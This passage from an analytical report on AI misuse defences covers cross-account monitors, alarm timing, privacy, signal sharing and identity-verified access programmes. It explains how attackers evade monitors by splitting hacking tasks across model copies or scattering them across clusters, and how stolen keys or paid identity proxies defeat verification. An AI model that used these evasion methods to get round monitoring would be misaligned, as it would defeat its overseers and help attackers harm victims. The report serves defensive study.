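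The scenarios contained far more attacks than a real service would. If half of them were attacks, Magnet must have flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a service with one malicious user in 10,000 would get about 357 false alarms for every 10,000 users, and only about one alarm in 480 would be right. The real false-alarm rate might be lower, because some of the harmless scenarios were failed attacks, which probably look more suspicious than ordinary use. Even so, a detector whose alarms are right 95% of the time in a balanced test may produce almost entirely false alarms in practice.

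Magnet can recognise only attacks that an expert has already broken down into parts, and the test covered just two kinds of harm. The test also assumed that each attacker used one account. If a thief rotated stolen keys, Magnet would record only a few signs of the attack under each key owner's account.

### Monitoring across accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest test of monitoring across accounts. Its monitor groups requests as they arrive, so it can refuse one before the model acts on it, whereas Clio analyses stored conversations in batches. The monitor does not need to know which accounts belong to the same person.

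An ordinary monitor first gives each new request a suspicion score. Software then adds the request to the group with the nearest centre, among groups of requests from all users, or starts a new group if none is close enough. The software keeps the most suspicious requests in each group. If the new request looks suspicious enough, or its group contains enough evidence from other sessions, a second model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

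Comparing a request with a limited number of group centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier request. Only a small share of requests go to the second model, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

The researchers also built an attack to test the monitor. A weaker model received a hacking task from a security competition and divided it among copies of GPT-5.2, each of which saw only one piece disguised as ordinary engineering. The weaker model solved none of the tasks by itself but between 36.7% and 40.0% with this help. An ordinary monitor almost always caught tasks divided within one conversation, but it caught only about 20% of these attacks at a modest false-alarm rate.

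The researchers then hid the attacks among harmless conversations. The table compares the two monitors at similar false-alarm rates and, in the last two rows, at the same detection rate. An attack counts as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught (%) | Harmless conversations with a refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
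| 10 | Single-conversation | 75.0 | 2.72 |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2 | 2.35–3.09 |
| 100 | Single-conversation | 55 | 1.47 |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8 | 1.47 |
| 100 | Single-conversation | 85.0 | 9.01 |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0 | 4.30 |

At the same false-alarm rate, the cross-account monitor caught about 11 percentage points more of the attacks. When set to catch 85% of them, it interrupted fewer than half as many harmless conversations. These gains are useful, but the lower false-alarm rate of 1.47% would mean about 400 refusals in 27,200 harmless conversations. The advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and a real service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

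Grouping requests by content can also mistake unrelated people for one attacker if they make the same set of requests, a weakness the test could not show. The researchers told their monitor to treat competition hacking tasks as forbidden to give it something realistic to detect. On a real service, requests from a class of students working on the same competition problem could look just like a divided attack.

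Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. Unlike real attackers, they could see its suspicion scores and groups. They found that disguising related tasks could scatter them over several groups and delay a review. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues responded by having the monitor check a set of related groups instead of just the nearest one. They acknowledge that an attacker who works hard enough at disguising tasks can still get some of them done.

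The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the red-teamers reused variants of the same attack even after switching accounts. It may help against systematic searches like the one for Claude's reasoning, but less against someone who already has a working jailbreak.

### Alarms that come too late

Monitoring across conversations and accounts takes time to build up evidence, and some attacks finish before there is enough to act on. In one break-in linked to ShinyHunters, Anthropic found that the criminals went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another, they used a single stolen token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A review the next day could have led to a ban and a warning to the victim, but it would not have prevented the theft.

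Other operations lasted long enough for a slow review to help. The French-speaking hacker who relied on stolen keys was active for a month, so an alarm after a week could have protected many of the later targets. Monitoring can also catch an operation before it begins. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The platform was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages on real people.

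Live monitoring can shorten the delay. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found that their live monitor caught divided attacks about 30% earlier than an ordinary monitor. However, a provider that acts on less evidence will also interrupt more honest users. It could reserve immediate refusals for requests that might cause serious harm within hours and send slower-moving cases to investigators.

### Privacy and missing records

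To connect conversations, a provider has to examine what people say in them, and many users share medical, legal or business details. Clio is designed to limit this intrusion. The model omits private details when it summarises a conversation and again when it describes a group of them. The system then discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes descriptions that still contain private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final groups.

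These protections may not stop someone who tries to get round them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to extract private information from Clio's summaries.

Discarding small groups also limits what Clio can find. A spam network with many accounts can form a group large enough to keep, but Clio would probably discard the conversations of one person planning something unusual from one account. Finding that person requires a monitor that follows individual users, which is more intrusive. A provider could reduce the intrusion by letting investigators read someone's messages only after an automated system finds a specific reason to suspect them. Since most alarms are likely to be false, investigators would still read many innocent people's conversations.

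Keeping more information can make detection less accurate. In an early version of the cross-account monitor, ambiguous requests stayed in the groups too long and caused many false alarms. A provider that deletes old, weak evidence could therefore protect privacy and improve accuracy, although a patient attacker might wait for the evidence to expire.

Customers with zero data retention are harder to monitor. The published Clio analysis excluded them, along with other business customers. A provider might be able to keep a suspicion score or a list like Magnet's for them without keeping the text, if the customer's agreement allows it. But if the score later triggered an alarm, investigators would have no conversation to read and could not easily tell a criminal from a security company.

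### Sharing signals between companies

Even a developer's complete records cover only its own service. The dating-app studio divided its work among several developers' models, so no developer could see the whole fraud. No monitor in these experiments combined records from different developers.

Companies can partly make up for this by sharing what they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp and uncovered a network of ChatGPT accounts, very likely based in Cambodia, used to run romance, investment and gambling scams and to impersonate police. The scammers' messages suggested that they had contacted hundreds of people and that some victims had lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI banned the accounts and passed further signals to other companies and the authorities.

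OpenAI's tip about Kenya is the clearest published example of one AI developer helping another find misuse. The practical benefit was probably small, because Anthropic found that the political posts had not reached any real people.

Anthropic has also shared information from its own investigations. It told the other AI companies that the dating-app studio was using their models, and told Apple and Google how the apps evaded review in their stores. It published the identifier shared by the French agency's news sites so that other companies could search for more of them. These signals are mostly technical traces and habits, which a company can share without handing over whole conversations.

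Public reports seldom describe what the recipients of shared findings did next. The chikungunya platform is a discouraging exception. Anthropic worked with partners to take down the relay networks that the platform used, and told the affected AI developers and government authorities what it had found, but the operator still returned quickly.

Shared signals can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly links a network address to an attacker and others ban everyone who uses it, an honest customer could lose access to several services. A company that receives a signal should therefore investigate, as Anthropic did in Kenya, and look for evidence on its own service before banning anyone.

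Sharing also helps only if the recipient can act, and no AI developer can close an account on a locally run system like Mali's surveillance platform.

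## Should access to risky capabilities depend on who is asking?

Besides monitoring what users do, a provider can find out who they are before giving them help that could be dangerous if misused. The argument for doing so is that when an honest user and an attacker send the same dual-use request, even a perfect classifier has to treat them alike.

### Two projects that passed the classifier

Such requests are common in toxicology because many poisons are also medicines or lead to them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites captopril, a blood-pressure drug developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Doctors also treat migraines with tiny doses of botulinum toxin (botox), which several countries pursued as a weapon.

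In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a researcher who used Claude to compile an atlas of toxins from several groups of venomous animals, and then to build software that optimised them. The researcher's stated aim was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other drugs. But the atlas contained starting points for molecules that paralyse as well as molecules that relieve pain. Some of these starting points came from toxins that are under export control because they could incapacitate people. The researcher cited articles about the dual-use nature of such work, so they evidently knew of the danger.

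A second researcher, the one who told Claude to keep the progress reports vague, redesigned toxins for a national research programme. The work covered part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic fever virus that the World Health Organization lists as a priority epidemic threat.

Both projects fell outside what Anthropic had designed its biological classifier to block. Anthropic concluded that no classifier could allow the beneficial work in such fields while preventing the harmful work. It now thinks the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology help is trusted access, where the provider gives risky capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Classifiers would still guard the most dangerous content.

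The two cases support only part of this conclusion. A stricter classifier could have stopped both projects, but it would also have stopped honest toxicologists. It is also unclear whether an identity check would have settled whether either researcher should have access. Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from unsupported countries, and it does not claim that either researcher intended harm. A check might have confirmed that each was a working scientist on a state-supported project, but Anthropic would still have had to decide whether to trust the state.

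Deciding access by who is asking is harder because people can be wrong about the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work, and could have honestly said so.

### What an identity check adds

An invented example shows what a check can achieve and what it costs. Let *m* be the share of malicious applicants who pass the check and *h* the share of honest ones who pass. The odds that an approved user is malicious are then:

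odds before the check × *m* / *h*

If malicious and honest users send identical requests, a classifier passes the same share of each, so *m* equals *h* and the odds that an approved user is malicious stay the same. An identity check can lower those odds. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is malicious, and the check passes 5% of malicious applicants and 80% of honest ones. Only about one approved user in 16,000 would be malicious, but the check would also turn away about 210 honest people for every malicious one it stopped.

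Stolen identities raise *m*, and demanding paperwork lowers *h*. Nobody outside the companies knows either number for a real programme.

### OpenAI's programmes

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added tiers for people willing to provide more proof that they defend computer systems. SecurityBrief reported that in April OpenAI began expanding the programme from a limited group to thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams defending critical software. Individuals apply through ChatGPT, and companies apply through OpenAI's sales staff.

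The highest tiers unlocked GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI trained for defensive work and gave fewer restrictions. It can analyse software without its source code, which helps defenders study malware but could also help attackers look for flaws in commercial products. TestingCatalog reported that the most permissive tier started with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. VPNCentral reported in *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* that some capabilities could carry extra limits where OpenAI cannot see how customers use them, such as under zero data retention.

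OpenAI now offers vetted customers its most capable models for dual-use security work through an enterprise application form, *Request Daybreak Access*. Applicants supply identification and explain their professional use. OpenAI does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse, and keeps its other cyber safeguards in place.

In biology, OpenAI first offered special access to selected institutions that already had service agreements with it. It considered their intended use and their biosafety and security controls. Approved institutions got more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocked help with weaponisation and continued to monitor them for abuse. Its programme for biology research requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for the organisation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The last requirement would exclude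 an accounting firm that asked about viruses, but it would be less effective against a state laboratory, whose mission may include the research that worries OpenAI.

### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic handled early exemptions from its biological and chemical weapons classifiers manually. In 2025, it exempted some users after checking whether their organisations were legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and protected their information.

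Anthropic now runs a larger scheme for security work, the *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers as revised on 6 October 2026. Ordinary secure programming, such as reviewing code or fixing known flaws, needs no approval.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | What Anthropic checks | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | None by default for organisations | Two days |
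| Red Team | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Also professional standing, such as an accreditation or a credited discovery of a flaw | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Also authority to test such systems, in a review with the US government | 25 | None |

An individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also state that they have certain security controls, which for the two higher tiers include background checks and company-controlled devices.

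Approval removes only some safeguards. Extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier, and someone with approval for hacking work gets no extra help with biology. By default, Anthropic keeps participants' data and has people review automated safety flags. A security firm also needs separate approval before it uses this access for clients. If Anthropic approves the firm's staff to do the work, the clients may receive only finished results and may not prompt the model. This rule should keep approved customers from reselling access.

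Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the general public, but at launch it blocked almost all biology questions on the model. When a classifier flags a question, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic set a wide safety margin, so the classifier also flags requests that are very probably harmless. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed this margin for biology, and the number of questions diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests.

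Questions to Fable about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic does not consider Fable usable for professional biology research. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program instead gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Diverting a question reduces the help a user gets but doesn't remove it. Opus 5 drafted an entire orthopoxvirus grant application in about an hour.

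Most customers never apply for any of this. Anthropic can still demand proof of identity from an ordinary account that shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. Most honest users never face these checks, but the checks begin only after an account looks suspicious, and a reseller with thousands of accounts loses little when one of them fails a check. The operator of the chikungunya platform came back with subscriptions registered to new identities.

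### Google as a host

Anthropic's rules for verified users also apply to customers who buy access to Claude through Google's cloud service. A customer has to link each cloud project to Anthropic's verification system and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. Otherwise, Anthropic might not see the requests of a customer it approved. For its own Gemini models, Google responded to the cases described earlier by disabling accounts and strengthening its models and classifiers, which do not depend on verifying a user's profession.

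### Has restricting access worked?

The near absence of misuse that Anthropic reported on its Fable and Mythos models is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for identity checks.

Fable 5 came out only in June, and US export controls then interrupted access to it. Turner reported in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that Anthropic was preparing to restore global access after the government lifted the controls. Fable was therefore available for less than three months of the period that Anthropic's report covers. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse, particularly by people skilled enough to avoid setting off the classifiers.

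Fable's customers do not have to prove their profession, so its record is mostly evidence about blocking. Zhipu, for example, gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable because the safeguards degraded the answers.

Mythos is the better test because Anthropic chose who could use it, but those users were few and carefully selected. One expansion added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries*. The October revision of the verification programme has since opened newer Mythos models to verified individuals, including people on ordinary paid subscriptions. The good record predates that change, and a much larger group of approved users will probably include some who are dishonest or careless with their passwords.

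The companies running these programmes could provide better evidence by publishing how many applicants they rejected for giving false information, how many approved users they later removed, and how often they found someone else controlling an approved account. A low removal rate would still be hard to interpret without knowing how closely the companies monitored approved users.

### Stolen identities and dishonest members

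Attackers already use keys stolen from other companies, and a key belonging to an approved security team would be more useful to them than an ordinary one. Anthropic guards against this by requiring organisations in the lowest tier to replace their keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will ban long-lived keys in that tier and require login methods that resist phishing.

Short-lived keys should help against thieves who collect old keys from public software packages, as the French-speaking hacker did. They help less against someone who is already inside a company's network. The criminals linked to ShinyHunters finished some of their break-ins within hours, so a seven-day key would have given them more than enough time.

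A criminal could also pay somebody with a clean record to show a passport and take the selfie. The check would then correctly identify a person who is not the user. This is harder in the higher tiers, where a whole organisation has to look genuine, but several of the security controls rely on the applicant's own statement.

Other members may be who they say they are and still misuse the access. For example, bounty hunters can apply for Anthropic's lowest tier, and one of the criminals linked to ShinyHunters said they had earned real bounties. Such a person would gain less from that tier because authorised penetration testing is reserved for the higher ones. Even in the higher tiers, Anthropic verifies the team more thoroughly than its targets. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. These checks discourage false claims of permission,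 because a liar now risks their reputation and their job, but the model still cannot tell whether the owner of a particular server agreed.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes three tiers of safeguards for biology, modelled on how banks identify customers when they open an account and then watch for suspicious transactions. The first tier verifies a researcher's identity and institution, and the other two screen the model's output and look for patterns in the researcher's behaviour. The paper argues that providers need both identity checks and monitoring, because identity checks alone will miss gradual misuse and monitoring alone may detect misuse without revealing who is responsible.

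Identity checks are easier to justify as a way to enforce bans and investigate attacks than as a way to keep every criminal out. With them in place, a banned user cannot simply open another account under an invented name, and investigators who trace an attack to a verified account have somewhere to start, even if its owner turns out to be a victim.

### Researchers and countries left out

AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security writer who asked Claude about a worm (a self-spreading program) built to steal credentials from Claude Code users. A classifier blocked the question, and the error message pointed the writer to the verification programme. Defenders trying to understand a new attack may not be able to wait two days for approval.

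pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a similar complaint on a larger scale. AI researchers reacted angrily when they learned that Fable would divert questions about biology, chemistry and security to an older model.

Independent workers have the most trouble getting access. Individuals can apply only for the lowest of Anthropic's security tiers, which does not cover penetration testing. A small testing firm can qualify for the next tier if it has recently been credited with finding a flaw, or if it holds one of several memberships or accreditations. Otherwise, it needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and evidence of recent work. These rules would exclude a capable freelancer who has just started out, but might let a careless employee of a large firm get access through the employer.

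OpenAI has tried to include a range of defenders. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists open-source security teams and vulnerability researchers alongside large enterprises among the first participants, on the principle that access should grow with trust. Lower tiers reduce the exclusion by giving people without credentials some help, but they do not remove it, because the people in the top tier are likely to be those whose institutions already had money and recognition.

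Scientists in a country that the provider does not serve cannot get access, whatever they can prove about themselves, even though most of the research that Anthropic linked to institutions of adversarial states was ordinary civilian science. Governments can restrict access further. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to a set of US organisations, after the US government approved this on 26 June, and was still negotiating access for its foreign partners (Anthropic, 2026).

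The case for excluding whole countries is that a state can run a weapons programme through scientists who know nothing about it, as the Soviet Union did. Checking an honest applicant's passport and university would not rule out this kind of misuse. But exclusion pushes some researchers towards resellers, who hide them from the provider. The provider might learn more by letting these researchers use a limited service under their own names, but it would have to trust documents from institutions that it has little means of checking.

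### Privacy and the power to decide

Identity checks can require users to share sensitive information. An applicant may have to submit a passport and a live photograph, then let the provider keep their conversations, which in security work can include unfixed flaws in an employer's systems. The theft of those records would itself be a serious breach.

Large customers have the same worry. According to the Initial Report (2026), Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed Anthropic's requirement to retain data for 30 days. Anthropic is developing an arrangement under which eligible organisations could store the data in cloud systems they control. Anthropic also lets some organisations with an exemption combine trusted access with zero data retention, but only for internal work. The exemption protects their secrets but removes much of the monitoring that *Know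 Your Scientist* describes as necessary.

Another question is who should decide which users are legitimate. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days. A security company's business could depend on Anthropic's decision, and some applicants may compete with Anthropic's own security products. The government helps review the highest tier, so that decision is not left entirely to a private company, but this gives one country's officials influence over who may test critical systems in other countries.

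Outside credentials reduce the company's discretion somewhat. Anthropic accepts professional accreditations and security certificates issued by other bodies, and *Know Your Scientist* would rely on the hiring, training and ethics reviews that research institutions already carry out. A published standard and an independent appeal would reduce it further, because a person who was wrongly refused could show that they met the same requirements as everyone else. For now, anyone who is refused, including a criminal, can try a rival developer.

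### Models that anyone can download

Access rules do not reach open-weight models, which people can run without an account.

Restricting a stronger model is still worthwhile if it can do something dangerous that freely available models cannot. Anthropic claims this about Fable 5 in biology, where its assessments indicated that the model could give malicious users capabilities they could not get elsewhere. If that is right, trusted access delays attackers for as long as the difference lasts. Once a downloadable model can do the same work, the restriction mainly burdens people who obey it, and a provider would have good reason to relax it for defenders first.
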